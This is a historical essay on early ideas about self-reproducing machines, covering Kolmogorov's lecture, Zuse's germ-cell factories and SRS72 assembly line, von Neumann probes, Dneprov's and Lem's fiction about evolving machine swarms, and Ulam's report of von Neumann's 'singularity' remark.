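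The argument changed little between versions. Tondl quotes the lecture from a 1962 Czech translation, and the passages on the bold cyberneticists, the finite human being and exact definitions all reappear in the 1968 text. The 1964 and 1968 texts both include the statement that materialism offers no argument against a positive answer. In a preface to the later version, Kolmogorov called the account essentially correct but warned that some of the wording was Rychkova's. A phrase in it that resembles one of von Neumann's would therefore be poor evidence of what Kolmogorov had read.

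### Did the question come from von Neumann?

Kolmogorov could easily have read von Neumann's account of self-reproduction. In the 1968 text he discusses Turing's "book" *Can a Machine Think?*, and the 1960 Russian edition of that essay includes von Neumann's 1948 lecture as an appendix. Kolmogorov also presented Barzdiņš's paper on growing automata to the Academy in 1964.

Kolmogorov's argument has none of the features peculiar to von Neumann's, namely the description tape, the universal constructor and the complexity threshold. Both men mention crystals, but von Neumann wanted a definition of self-reproduction that would exclude them, while Kolmogorov treated a growing crystal as an intermediate case between things that act purposefully and things that don't. Kolmogorov thought such cases were inevitable.

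An undated outline for a work on the foundations of cybernetics, found among Kolmogorov's papers, has no such features either. He put reproduction under the same heading as the chemical basis of life. Further down he listed ways systems improve, beginning with Darwin's variation and selection. "Artificial living beings" come at the end, as an example of systems that another system has programmed, so in this plan, at least, they are designed rather than evolved.

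Kolmogorov also does not name von Neumann. The people he mentions in the 1968 text include Turing, the physiologist Ivan Pavlov and the science-fiction writers Stanisław Lem and Ivan Yefremov. *From Idea to Reality* also quotes from the 1961 and 1964 versions and reports no reference to von Neumann in them. The omission is weak evidence because this was a popular lecture, and a technical design might have lost the audience. It is still a little surprising, because von Neumann's design would have answered half of the first question.

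The most likely source of Kolmogorov's question is a general discussion to which von Neumann had contributed, though no document proves it. Kolmogorov introduced the question as one that people often asked, and told Berg that his ideas were "not at all new" and that many Soviet colleagues shared them. By 1961 Wiener, Ashby and the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask were all writing about machines that reproduce or evolve. The argument from materialism does not come from von Neumann.

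The other participants do not connect von Neumann with self-reproducing machines. Borshchev and colleagues cite *Avtomaty*, the Russian volume that contains his paper on unreliable parts, but only for another author's essay on robots. Tondl cites the same volume and mentions von Neumann only in connection with reliability, although Kopřiva had described the constructor in Czech a year earlier. Kolman gives no source for his self-reproducing machines. His qualification "in the final analysis" resembles the "ultimately" that Székely had added because of von Neumann, but anyone who imagines machines building machines would need a similar phrase.

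### What there was to fear

Kolmogorov ended by urging people to give up their "silly and senseless fear" of automata that imitate them. He wanted them to feel satisfaction instead that human beings, who not long ago had found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible, could create such complex and beautiful things. He thought that understanding how the mind works would not make its achievements any less valuable.

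Kolmogorov was addressing a fear of humiliation. Some people found it repulsive that science might describe a person completely enough to encode them and send them elsewhere by telegraph. His answer is reasonable as a response to that fear, but it does not address machines that harm people. The only hostile machine in his text is from Lem's story "The Friend", in which a machine wants to control humanity. He recommended the story as witty and interesting, and drew no warning from it.

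In their foreword, Berg and colleagues mentioned that some scholars were discussing whether machines would displace people, and replied that cybernetic devices do only what people have designed them to do. They wrote that this would remain true even in the "almost fantastic" case of machines that reproduce themselves or make improved versions. Like Kolman, they assumed that people would control machines because people had designed them.

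It guarantees less than they assumed, because Moore's artificial plants could fill the oceans even if each did exactly what its designer intended. None of these philosophers and mathematicians considered how many machines there might be. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had already explored that question in a story about machines that copy themselves on an island.

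## Self-building factories: Konrad Zuse's germ-cell and later space proposals

Four years before Kolmogorov asked whether machines could reproduce, the German engineer Konrad Zuse (1910–1995) asked what equipment they would need to do so. Zuse had trained as a civil engineer, and in 1941 he presented a working binary computer that followed a program. On 28 May 1957 the Technical University of Berlin gave him an honorary doctorate. In his speech, *Gedanken zur Automation und zum Problem der technischen Keimzelle* (1957) ("Thoughts on Automation and the Problem of the Technical Germ-Cell"), he described factories that build factories.

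Zuse started from a workshop with enough different machines to copy every machine in it. Such a workshop could make other things too, so he asked for the simplest workshop that could grow into a complete industrial plant. He called it the technical germ-cell and compared its development with a mathematical axiom system, presumably because a few axioms can generate a whole theory.

He then imagined the workshop building a slightly smaller copy of itself, which would build a smaller one again. If each copy were half the length of its parent (the figure is not Zuse's), the twentieth generation from a one-metre machine would be a thousandth of a millimetre long. Zuse called the microscopic end product the "real germ-cell". Running the steps in reverse would turn it back into a full-sized factory. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he thought future engineers might plant factories instead of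 building them, and then supply only energy and raw materials.

Halving a machine's dimensions divides its surface area by four but its weight by eight, so forces that act on surfaces, such as sticking and friction, matter more as a machine shrinks. Zuse knew that small machines would need different physical principles and manufacturing methods, but he left the problem to later research.

At the end of the speech he suggested that germ-cells could also manufacture computing devices, and that this might be a way to evolve an artificial intelligence that could handle "inventions and mathematical developments" better than people. He gave no mechanism, and he asked the audience to forgive him for letting his imagination go further than was usual at scientific meetings.

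Two years later, in a 1959 lecture, the American physicist Richard Feynman proposed a similar idea, "a billion tiny factories, models of each other", all drilling and stamping at once. Eibisch (2012), in *Eine Maschine baut eine Maschine baut eine Maschine …*, compares the two speeches and concludes that the men worked independently. Both men stressed the economic benefit and pointed to the living cell, which stores its instructions in a tiny space. Feynman's speech became famous among engineers who build very small devices, while hardly anyone noticed Zuse's.

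### Closure

Zuse's workshop has to make every part it needs, which engineers call closure. In an invented example, a workshop has three machines that contain only four kinds of part, and somebody supplies the iron and electricity.

| Machine | What it does | Parts it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace | Casts frames | Frame, screws |
| Lathe | Turns shafts and screws | Frame, screws, shafts, 2 ball bearings |
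| Arm | Puts machines together | Frame, screws, shafts, 6 ball bearings |

The workshop makes frames, shafts and screws but no ball bearings, and each new workshop needs eight. With 80 bearings in the storeroom, it and its descendants can build ten more workshops in total. If every workshop builds one copy per year, there are two after a year, four after two years and eight after three. In the fourth year, there are only enough bearings for three more. Growth then stops at eleven workshops, however much iron is left, so the benefit of closure isn't proportional to how many of the four kinds of part a workshop can make.

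The owner could add a machine that grinds bearings, but that machine needs a grinding wheel, which nothing in the workshop can make. Each new machine may need another part that the workshop can't make. Michael Arbib called this the "fixed point problem of components". The parts the machines contain have to match the parts they can make. It may be easier to reduce the kinds of parts the machines need. If the designer replaces the ball bearings with plain iron sleeves, which the lathe can turn, the workshop is closed, although its shafts will run less smoothly.

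Von Neumann's floating machine avoids this problem because its surroundings contain every part it needs. In the workshop example, ball bearings, lathe parts and everything else would keep drifting past the arm. This let von Neumann concentrate on how the machine reads and copies its own description.

In *Architekturen maschineller Selbstreproduktion*, Trogemann (2008) takes up the philosopher Gotthard Günther's 1957 prediction that engineers would work with two materials, matter and information. Machines need to handle both to multiply and develop on their own. Von Neumann solved the information half, and Zuse worked on the matter half. In his 1957 speech, Zuse did not address how the workshop would store or pass on its instructions.

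Zuse returned to the subject with a 28-page typescript, *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* ("On Self-Reproducing Systems"), which he completed in November 1966. He published an article under the same title in 1967. According to *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, the article introduced the *Rahmen*, or frame, which is everything external that a system depends on, such as materials, energy, finished parts, tools and information. A system with a simpler frame is more independent. In the workshop example, the frame includes iron, electricity and ball bearings.

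This lets an engineer start with a system that is far from closed and improve it in stages. Zuse wanted to standardise parts radically so the frame would have to supply fewer kinds. He also suggested leaving the control equipment outside the system. He acknowledged that it was then doubtful whether the system reproduced *itself*, but he expected this arrangement to be the most useful in practice.

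### What Zuse built

Zuse's plan began with an assembly robot built by hand. People would feed it finished parts identical to its own, and it would screw them together into a second robot, which would build a third. Later generations would receive simpler supplies and do more of the work themselves, first cutting parts, then making tools, measuring instruments and control equipment. Eventually people would deliver only raw material, and the systems might have their own power stations. If each system built several others, they would multiply as living cells do.

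In 1969 and 1970 Zuse used money from the West German research ministry to build a device that takes a screw from a magazine, moves it into position and turns it to join two workpieces. His son Horst and an employee of his former company, Zuse KG, wrote the control program.

The papers Zuse left behind show that he next examined whether an assembly line "within the framework of self-reproducing systems" was feasible (*Studie über die Durchführbarkeit der Forschungsaufgabe*, 1970). Two expert reviews, one from the Technical University of Berlin, followed in the autumn of 1971 and are filed together as *Gutachten zum Projekt Zuses* (1971). Zuse signed a seven-page final report, *Montagestraße im Rahmen sich selbst reproduzierender Systeme* (1972), on 30 June 1972. Eibisch writes that Zuse paid for the assembly line himself, but the reviews and the final report suggest that he was also dealing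 with a sponsor for part of the time.

Zuse worked on the line, the SRS72, in his studio in Hünfeld from 1970 to 1974. It is three metres long, about one metre wide and, on its table, one and a half metres high. Five units run on four rails: the screw-setter on one side, two carriages on the other side that fetch workpieces, and two in the middle that hold them.

The fetching carriages pick up a workpiece with threaded holes and hand it to the holding carriages, then return for a second piece and line it up with the first. The screw-setter joins the two. Zuse built the line from standard parts with dimensions based on a four-millimetre unit, and it has 26 independent directions of movement.

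The SRS72 never reproduced, and it may never have worked. Zuse provided connections for a control unit, but there is no control program for the line and no exact description of how it was meant to operate. Some parts show wear, and a photograph shows a power connection, but Eibisch found no sign in Zuse's papers or in witnesses' accounts that anyone ever ran it. Zuse gave up the project after 1974 for unknown reasons.

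The Deutsches Museum in Munich acquired the line in 2006. In 2010 it was in many separate parts, which Nora Eibisch, then a doctoral student in conservation, reassembled from Zuse's sketches, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM). She thought getting the line to run would be too speculative, so she documented it in computer drawings instead.

Even in working order, the SRS72 would have been only the starting point of Zuse's plan. It was designed to do roughly what the arm does in the invented workshop, with people supplying everything else, and it could not have made any of its own parts.

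### Did Zuse need von Neumann?

Zuse came up with the self-building factory on his own. *From Idea to Reality* cites his handwritten notebooks of 1941 as confirmation that he had been thinking along these lines long before his speech. Taylor and Dorin make this point to rule out Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac* (1955), which ends with factories launching miniature seeds of new factories into space, as his source. The date also rules out von Neumann as a source. Taylor and Dorin don't quote the notes, so it is less certain that Zuse had already thought of shrinking the workshop.

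Zuse discusses self-reproducing systems in his memoir, *The Computer My Life*, in the chapter on the end of the war. This fits an early date, although a memoir is weaker evidence than a notebook. He also writes there that he saw the practical problems as "the actual bottlenecks". This explains how his interest differed from von Neumann's, but not when he learned of von Neumann's work.

He may have known something of it by 1957. The German summary printed with his speech describes workshops that can rebuild themselves as a problem "already discussed elsewhere", and the French version has "in another essay" in place of "elsewhere". That essay could be von Neumann's 1948 lecture, Kemeny's article, Moore's proposal for artificial plants or something by Zuse himself.

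Eibisch states that Zuse knew von Neumann's work and wanted to solve in practice what von Neumann had solved in theory, but gives no date. Zuse returned to the subject in 1966, the year Burks's edition was published, and now used the term "self-reproducing" in his titles. The term was common by then, so neither fact proves that he had read the book.

Von Neumann's most distinctive idea, the description tape, is missing from the 1957 speech, and ten years later Zuse still preferred to keep the control equipment outside. His long-term plan did allow each system to pass on control information to the next. He could equally have taken that from von Neumann or from biology, because he compared his systems with cells, which carry their information in chromosomes. His remark about machines that invent better than people doesn't suggest von Neumann's influence either, because it involves no critical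 level of complexity.

Moore's article came out seven months before the speech and also describes machines that turn raw materials into more machines. Zuse could have borrowed the idea from it, but a growing cell would have been enough to suggest it. Moore wanted small or thin machines for the sake of sunlight, whereas Zuse wanted a microscopic seed that would grow large again, which neither Moore nor von Neumann had proposed.

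Von Neumann's influence is more plausible in *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space", 1969), where Zuse treated the cosmos as a network of automata. The network resembles von Neumann's grid of cells, but the work is a theory of physics and does not deal with factories.

In 1979 the American physicist Freeman Dyson proposed going beyond von Neumann's single machine to a "germ cell of a higher organism", whose varied descendants would work together. This is close to Zuse's idea and even uses his word, but Dyson built explicitly on von Neumann and did not cite Zuse. Both men drew on the same biological model, so the shared term can be misleading as a sign of influence.

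### Self-reproducing spacecraft

Zuse mentioned space travel in the 1967 article, and in a 1973 manuscript, *Information und Evolution*, he imagined placing germ-cells on other planets. They would take in raw materials, multiply and develop into complex installations, and nature would spread from the Earth into the universe. Since he didn't publish the manuscript, it probably didn't influence the American authors who proposed similar machines over the next few years.

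The idea is older than any of these proposals, and *More Recent Developments* gives priority to J. D. Bernal, who described self-reproducing space colonies in 1929. Arbib combined the idea with automata theory in 1974, in a chapter on whether intelligent beings might evolve on other planets and communicate with us. He had designed a self-reproducing automaton in the 1960s, so in his case the link with von Neumann is clear.

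Arbib wanted to solve a communication problem. A radio signal that spreads in all directions weakens with distance, but machines that reproduce as they travel can fill the gaps that open between them. To stay equally dense on an expanding sphere, they must quadruple in number whenever its radius doubles. Between 10 and 11 light years from home, for example, their number must increase by 21%. Arbib suggested that they reproduce each time they cover a fixed distance, but this would eventually produce far too many, because their number would grow exponentially while the surface of the sphere grows only with the square of its radius.

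The British writer Chris Boyce discussed such probes in a 1979 book. According to Darling's *von Neumann probe*, Boyce said he got the idea from Arbib's chapter. If Boyce relied on Arbib alone, he got von Neumann's idea indirectly. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) credits the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell with the first serious proposal for interstellar probes, though Bracewell's probes did not reproduce. Freitas also names Boyce and Nigel Calder as recent authors on self-organising machines.

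Freitas's paper was the first quantitative engineering study of a complete self-reproducing starship, and he paid particular attention to closure. He estimated about a thousand years per generation, assuming that space and manufacturing technology improved roughly tenfold. If every probe built one copy in that time, a single probe would have more than 130 billion descendants after 37 generations, or 37,000 years. That is comparable to the number of stars in the galaxy, so the time needed to cross the galaxy would matter more than the time to build the probes.

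The American physicist Frank Tipler used this kind of growth in 1980 to argue that no other intelligent species exists in the galaxy. He reasoned that any species interested in interstellar communication would eventually develop a self-reproducing universal constructor. Sending one to another star would let the species use that system's resources, and the machine would never become obsolete because its owners could radio it plans for newer devices. Such machines should therefore have reached us by now, but we see none.

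Tipler's argument requires only one species to have sent out probes, so it is hard to answer by saying that most species would not bother. But a probe could be sitting unnoticed in the solar system, or every species able to build one might have decided against releasing something it could not recall.

Tipler called these spacecraft "von Neumann probes" in the same paper, the earliest use of the name that Taylor and Dorin cite. He chose the name because his argument depends on universal construction as well as copying. However, von Neumann's accounts of self-reproduction do not mention spacecraft, and the name has encouraged people to credit him with the whole idea. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, for instance, traces Gregory Benford's story "Dark Sanctuary" (1979) to von Neumann's ideas on self-replicating probes. Freitas and Merkle object even to calling every self-replicating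 machine a "von Neumann machine", because they think such names cause confusion.

German writers have since adopted the name. Eibisch calls the concept a *Von-Neumann-Sonde*, traces it to the theory in Burks's edition and notes its similarity to Zuse's 1973 manuscript. It remains an open question whether Soviet writers on extraterrestrial civilisations, a subject that also interested Kolmogorov, discussed self-reproducing probes and credited them to von Neumann.

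In 1980 a NASA study led by the American computer scientist Richard Laing examined a factory that would grow on the Moon. Its participants worried about losing control of such machines. They expected that a machine able to reproduce in unfamiliar surroundings would probably also need to reprogram itself to some extent, which could let it change in ways its makers had not foreseen. Freitas, who took part in the study, and Merkle later argued that engineers could prevent this by designing machines that cannot evolve and by keeping people in charge of their control systems or raw materials. People could stop a workshop that depends on deliveries of ball bearings by withholding them, but they could not stop a probe at another star this way, because it has to find all its materials there.

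## Machines that multiply out of control in Soviet and Polish fiction

In Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), machines build copies of themselves out of metal. When the metal runs out, they cut one another up for more, and one of them kills the engineer who brought them because he has metal in his false teeth. In *The Invincible* (1964), a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, machines abandoned on a planet have evolved over millions of years into swarms of tiny ones. Both writers could have heard of von Neumann's theory, but neither plot depends on it.

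### Ten crates and a toy crab

Dneprov (1919–1975), whose real name was Anatoly Mitskevich, was a physicist. According to Larque Press, he worked at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His story is about an engineer called Cookling and the narrator, Bud, who first met at a military firing ground. They land with ten crates on a round island no more than two miles across, and their ship will return in twenty days.

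Seven of the crates hold only lumps of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days carting the metal around the island in a luggage barrow and leaving it in heaps, some of all three metals and others of only one. Cookling has Bud bury part of the stock. The last crate contains a single machine that looks like a toy crab and weighs no more than ten pounds. It has six claws, two pairs of thin tentacles that reach into its mouth, and a small mirror on its back that turns to follow the sun. When Bud's shadow falls on it, it walks back into the light, then goes down to the sea to drink.

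Cookling says that they have come to test Darwin's theory. Bud doesn't believe him, but it is true. By the next morning there are two crabs. Cookling explains that lathes already make parts for other lathes, which gave him the idea of a machine that makes a complete copy of itself. He wants to use the crabs as a weapon. If released in an enemy country, they would turn its tanks and guns into more crabs.

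The first model isn't good enough for this, so Cookling relies on competition among the crabs to improve it. Because they copy themselves slightly inaccurately, some will be stronger or faster than others. Once metal is scarce, he expects the better crabs to take it from the worse ones, and he plans to collect the winners.

*From Idea to Reality* quotes von Neumann's remark that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without saying "in what milieu it operates". Cookling arranges the milieu carefully, burying some metal to favour crabs that can dig and heaping each metal separately to favour crabs that travel. But a good crab on his island is one that gets metal and keeps it, and sparing the engineer brings it no advantage. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes how the competition does produce more effective weapons, but a large evolved crab then goes after Cookling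 for the valuable metal in his mouth.

### Doubling against a fixed stock of metal

Suppose each of the seven crates holds 700 pounds of metal, and each crab weighs ten pounds and builds one copy a day without wasting any metal. The 4,900 pounds would be enough for 490 new crabs. The crab's weight is Dneprov's upper limit, and the other figures are invented.

| Day | Crabs | Metal left (pounds) |
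|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,900 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,750 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,270 |
| 7 | 128 | 3,630 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,350 |
| 9 | 491 | 0 |

On the eighth day nearly half the metal is left on the beach, and on the ninth it is gone. Twice as much metal would have lasted only one more day. To keep doubling until the ship returned on the twentieth day, the crabs would have needed more than ten million pounds of metal, or about 4,750 tonnes.

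From the ninth day on, a crab can build another only by taking an existing one apart, so their number can no longer rise, and it falls if the crabs get bigger. The metal in 491 ten-pound crabs is enough for only 49 hundred-pound ones.

The shortage also changes which crabs do well. While metal is plentiful, the crabs that copy themselves fastest leave the most offspring. Once it runs short, crabs that can overpower other crabs have the advantage. Cookling wanted roughly this ability, since a crab that can dismantle an armed machine might also be able to dismantle a gun, but he had not considered that he was carrying metal himself.

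### Did Dneprov know the American articles?

Von Neumann's full theory appeared eight years after the story, so it could not have influenced it. But the 1948 lecture had been in print in English since 1951, and *Scientific American* had published Kemeny's article in 1955 and Moore's in 1956. A physicist at an Academy institute could plausibly have seen that magazine.

Moore's article is the most likely source of the three. Like Moore's artificial plants, Dneprov's crab lives on a beach, runs on sunlight and takes in seawater, and it is small and mobile. Cookling also lets his machines evolve, which Moore had advised against. Dneprov may have read Moore and written a story about what could go wrong.

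Each of these details also has a reason within the story, which is evidence against a borrowing. Cookling needs an island so that the crabs can't get away, and islands have beaches. Sunlight saves him from having to bring fuel, and by 1958 satellites were already carrying solar cells. Dneprov also has Cookling bring ingots, which skips what Moore considered the hardest part, the chemical engineering needed to get pure materials out of air, water and sand. Poul Anderson's American story "Epilogue" (1962) has factory barges that copy themselves using minerals from the ocean, and Freitas and Merkle consider that story "more clearly derived from Moore's speculations".

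The story contains even less that points to von Neumann himself. In his remark about lathes, Cookling starts as von Neumann did, with a machine tool that makes parts, but he doesn't see the loss of complexity that puzzled von Neumann, and his account includes no complexity threshold.

The plot doesn't need a description tape either, only offspring that resemble their parents with small differences. If crabs copied themselves by measuring their own parts, one that had bent a claw in a fight would build young with bent claws, which could not happen with von Neumann's tape. *The Next Evolution*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, calls inheriting acquired changes Lamarckian. Cookling's competition could produce a better weapon under either system, although it might take longer if the crabs passed on their damage.

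*Robot Evolution* notes echoes of another American work, Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), in which small self-manufacturing robots also serve as weapons and turn on people. An American pulp magazine was probably harder to find in Moscow than *Scientific American*, and the robots evolve differently. Dick's learn to design their own successors, some of which look human, whereas the copies that Dneprov's crabs make differ only by accident.

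Dneprov most likely got the idea for his crabs from Darwin, whom Cookling names, and from automated machine tools. Moore's article may have prompted him to combine the two, in which case von Neumann's influence would be indirect, but the story doesn't resemble the article closely enough to establish that it did.

### How hard it is to attribute "Autofac"

Attribution is difficult even for Philip K. Dick, an American author whose papers and interviews scholars have studied closely. His story "Autofac" (1955) is set after a nuclear war, when a network of automatic factories keeps supplying the survivors with goods and strips the planet of raw materials to do it. The institute that programmed the factories has been destroyed or can't reach them, so nobody can tell them that the war is over. The survivors discover that two factories are short of tungsten and use a pile of it as bait to start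 a war between them. At the end, a damaged factory shoots out metal seeds, which grow into miniature factories.

Freitas and Merkle suspect that von Neumann influenced Dick. They argue that Dick had "probably read" von Neumann's work on self-reproduction because he wrote about von Neumann's game theory. In a student essay, *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, Srinivasan (2001) says more cautiously that Dick "could have possibly read" von Neumann's earlier papers on automata. Both arguments rely on Dick's interest in game theory, which is weak evidence because game theory was well known by the early 1950s, and someone could learn a good deal about it without coming across the 1951 volume that contained the lecture on automata.

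The popular articles appeared too late to be Dick's sources. Freitas and Merkle report a claim that he finished "Autofac" by 11 October 1954, six months before Kemeny's article came out. According to their bibliography, his literary agency had received the manuscript of *Second Variety* earlier still, on 3 October 1952. If Dick took the idea of self-manufacturing machines from von Neumann, he must have read the 1948 lecture or heard about it. The lecture had been in print for four years when "Autofac" appeared, contrary to the online definition that opens Srinivasan's essay, according to which the story seems to precede von Neumann's original paper.

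Srinivasan compares the factories with five questions von Neumann asked about automata:

- Can one machine carry out every logical operation?
- Can machines build machines?
- Can one machine build all the others?
- Can a machine reproduce itself and do other work too?
- Can machines evolve from simpler to more complicated types?

The factories in "Autofac" meet all five criteria, though they meet the last two only in the closing scene. They are therefore von Neumann machines in the modern sense. This doesn't show where Dick got the idea, because any story about an all-purpose factory that seeds better factories would also meet the criteria.

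Dick's own comment suggests that the idea came from biology. He thought that fully automated factories might begin to show the instinct for survival that living things have, "and perhaps develop similar solutions". He could have had this idea without von Neumann, although he doesn't rule out von Neumann's influence.

For comparison, Taylor describes how Fred Stahl, an American mathematics student, documented his own borrowing from von Neumann. Stahl read Kemeny's article at sixteen and Penrose's article on self-reproducing blocks four years later. He wrote afterwards that he had wanted a digital version of von Neumann's machine whose creatures could kill and eat each other. He ran the program in February 1960 on an IBM computer at Wayne State University in Detroit.

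Stahl's world was a ring of 1,350 ten-digit numbers. A creature was a short program that moved along the ring, "ate" any nonzero number, and copied itself once it had eaten as much as its own size. The first creature had one offspring and started on a second. The offspring ate its unfinished sibling and later killed its parent by eating part of it. The offspring was a sterile mutant, so the population died out.

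There is no sign that Stahl knew Dneprov's story, but his run illustrates Cookling's unstated assumption that selection needs a population large enough to survive bad copies. Stahl's world ended because one of its two programs was faulty, while a single faulty crab among several hundred would hardly matter. Taylor suggests that a lower mutation rate might have let the first creature produce several exact copies before anything went wrong.

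### Why simple machines win in *The Invincible*

In Lem's novel *The Invincible*, a heavily armed spaceship of that name goes to the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*. The crew find the *Condor* standing in the desert with its people dead. Before they died, they had apparently lost their memories and behaved like infants, and there are tooth marks in the soap. Animals live in the sea but not on land. A mass of metal looks like a ruined city from a distance, but nobody could ever have lived in it.

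Lauda, one of the ship's biologists, infers that a spaceship from another civilisation landed on the planet millions of years ago. Its crew died, but its robots survived and began to build others. With no one to look after them, they adapted to the planet and competed for what they needed. The large and clever ones died out. Two kinds did better: stationary machines that lived on sunlight, whose remains are the "city", and tiny flying ones, which eventually defeated everything else on land.

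Each of the tiny machines has only a few simple reactions. When something threatens them, they join into a black cloud that can act as a whole and produce a magnetic field strong enough to wipe people's memories and robots' electronic brains. When the danger has passed, the machines separate.

One reason selection would favour simple machines is that they need fewer kinds of part. Once a robot's makers and their factories are gone, a single missing kind stops it from reproducing, and a complicated robot needs many kinds. Suppose (the figures are not Lem's) that each kind of part is available 99.9% of the time. A machine that needs ten kinds can then complete a copy 99% of the time, while one that needs a thousand can do so only 37% of the time. The chance of ten successful generations in a row is about 90% for the simple machine and about one in 22,000 for the complicated one. Zuse's workshop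 faced the same closure problem, but here natural selection solves it instead of an engineer.

A large robot uses a lot of energy and has to find fuel, but a very small one can run on sunlight, which is why Moore wanted his plants small or thin. A swarm may also be able to replace a million small machines destroyed in an attack, whereas a large robot stops working for good if it loses one vital part.

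The last reason is the cloud's weapon, a magnetic field that erases memory, which makes a complicated brain a weakness because it has the most memory to lose. The *Invincible*'s crew send out their most powerful fighting machine, the Cyclops, which fires antimatter and can defend itself against almost any physical attack. The cloud disables its electronic brain, and the crew then have to destroy the Cyclops before it destroys them.

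Selection favors bigger machines in Dneprov's story and smaller ones on Regis III because different resources are scarce. On Dneprov's island, the best remaining source of metal is other crabs, and bigger crabs are better at taking it. On Regis III, sunlight is available to every machine, so those that need less energy have the advantage.

### Lem's swarm and von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann was interested in machines that build offspring more complicated than themselves, but on Regis III the robots' descendants become simpler. This doesn't contradict him, because his complexity threshold concerns what a machine is able to build, not what selection will favour. A machine above the threshold can also build simpler offspring, and in some surroundings these will leave more descendants.

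The tiny machines presumably have far fewer parts than the millions von Neumann guessed at, but like Langton's loops they could still reproduce if their surroundings supplied much of the necessary complexity. *From Idea to Reality* retells an extreme example of this that the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby gave in 1962. A yawn reproduces itself in a room full of people, and nearly all the complexity it needs is in the people. Lem doesn't need to settle how much help his machines get, because his plot depends on which machines survive and not on how they copy themselves.

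He also moves the complexity from the single machine to the cloud. One unit can do very little, but the cloud can coordinate an attack on a spaceship's best weapon. Von Neumann's constructor is one large machine that contains everything it needs. The chapter *The Next Evolution* calls this design monolithic and contrasts it with a "swarm-like" system, in which thousands or millions of machines would reproduce only as a group. The French physician Théophile de Bordeu had already compared the living body to a swarm of bees in the eighteenth century.

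### What Lem could have read

Lem had better access to von Neumann's ideas than Dneprov had. By 1964 the 1948 lecture was available in English and in Russian, which Lem could read, and Kemeny's article was nine years old. Lem also followed cybernetics from early on. He later recalled reading Norbert Wiener in the late 1940s while working for a scientific circle in Kraków that received books from North America. Those books would not have told him much about self-reproduction. Wiener added a chapter on self-reproducing machines to *Cybernetics* only in the second edition of 1961, and his example was an electronic circuit that imitates another circuit, not a machine that builds one.

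Lem's non-fiction is a better place than *The Invincible* to look for von Neumann's influence. His *Summa Technologiae*, a book on the future of technology, came out in the same year as the novel. One of its chapters, "A Lampoon of Evolution", has sections on constructing life, constructing death and "Error-based Constructs". A writer with these interests is likely to have come across von Neumann's automata. The strongest argument that the novel derives from von Neumann's theory is therefore that Lem knew the field, had years to find the theory, and wrote about what happens when self-reproducing machines evolve, the question von Neumann had left open.

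That argument rests on access and subject, but the details of the novel don't support it. The story has no description tape, no universal constructor and no critical level of complexity. Lauda is a biologist, and he reasons as a biologist would about an island where a few introduced species have driven out the rest. Naturalists had long known from parasites and cave animals that evolution can simplify organisms. Lem could have got the idea of a swarm of simple units from insects and bacteria alone, and Joanna Zylinska, who translated *Summa Technologiae* into English, says one of the book's questions is what human societies have in common with colonies of bacteria. If Lem did start from von Neumann, he kept only the premise that machines can reproduce, which by 1964 he could have found in dozens of places.

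The Polish text is the best place to look for closer verbal parallels. The 1973 English version was translated from the German one, so a phrase in it that resembles von Neumann's may come from a translator.

An interview in which Dneprov or Lem named his source would be stronger evidence than any of this. Taylor and Dorin don't cite one in their account of Dneprov, and Freitas and Merkle give only publication details for Lem's novel. On present evidence, both stories are best classed as independent of von Neumann's own texts, though it is quite possible that Dneprov or Lem got the general idea from someone else's account.

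### Harm without a motive

In most earlier fiction about machines that make machines, a person or a machine wants power. Čapek's robots come to despise people. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain builds an army but avoids making its soldiers clever enough to revolt. *The Next Evolution* finds that the most prominent theme in the early literature is the fear that machines will replace humans as the dominant intelligent species, and in several of these works the machines speed up their own evolution by designing better successors.

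A year before Dneprov's story, the American George R. Price published "The Maker of Computing Machines", which *From Idea to Reality* summarises. Its inventor wants kind and cooperative robots but can't turn those qualities into explicit goals. Instead, he gives them simple goals, such as finding fuel and keeping themselves in repair, and lets them work out the rest from experience. They learn to torture and kill one another. As in Dneprov's story, nobody intended this outcome, but here it arises because each robot learns ways to pursue its goals.

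In both stories, the harm comes from numbers and selection, not from any hostility toward humans. Dneprov's crabs don't learn, and the tiny machines on Regis III barely have goals. A crab that takes metal wherever it finds it leaves more copies than one that doesn't, so after enough generations the island is full of crabs that will take metal even from a man's mouth. Lem's machines attack people because reacting violently to large moving objects with internal electrical activity once helped their ancestors survive against other robots.

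Dneprov and Lem showed machines multiplying on a limited supply, making copies that differ, and producing a result that no person or machine had chosen. Earlier writers had anticipated parts of this. In 1879 George Eliot sketched a world run by machines without consciousness. The factories in Dick's "Autofac" ruin the Earth, but they do it by following their programmers' orders. Moore warned of both multiplication and evolution in 1956, but he gave each only a sentence or two.

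If the machines have no motive, the usual remedies in such stories don't work. People can't bargain with the crabs, as the besieged humans in *R.U.R.* try to do with the robots, and there is no central brain to destroy. Lem's characters argue about this, and some want to sterilise the planet to avenge the dead. Rohan, the ship's second-in-command, goes out alone to search for missing men and watches the swarm form a huge moving pattern above him without attacking. He comes back convinced that there is nobody on Regis III to punish and that people should leave it alone.

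## What Ulam reported: an approaching "essential singularity"

Von Neumann's accounts of self-reproduction contain no warning about machines like Dneprov's crabs or Lem's swarm. His reputation for foreseeing a break in human history rests largely on one sentence, which Ulam published a year after von Neumann died.

### One sentence in an obituary

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that this progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in what he called the "history of the race", and that human life in its familiar form could not go on past that point.

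Ulam does not say when the conversation took place or who else was there. He and von Neumann began to correspond in late 1934, so it could have been at any time in the next 22 years.

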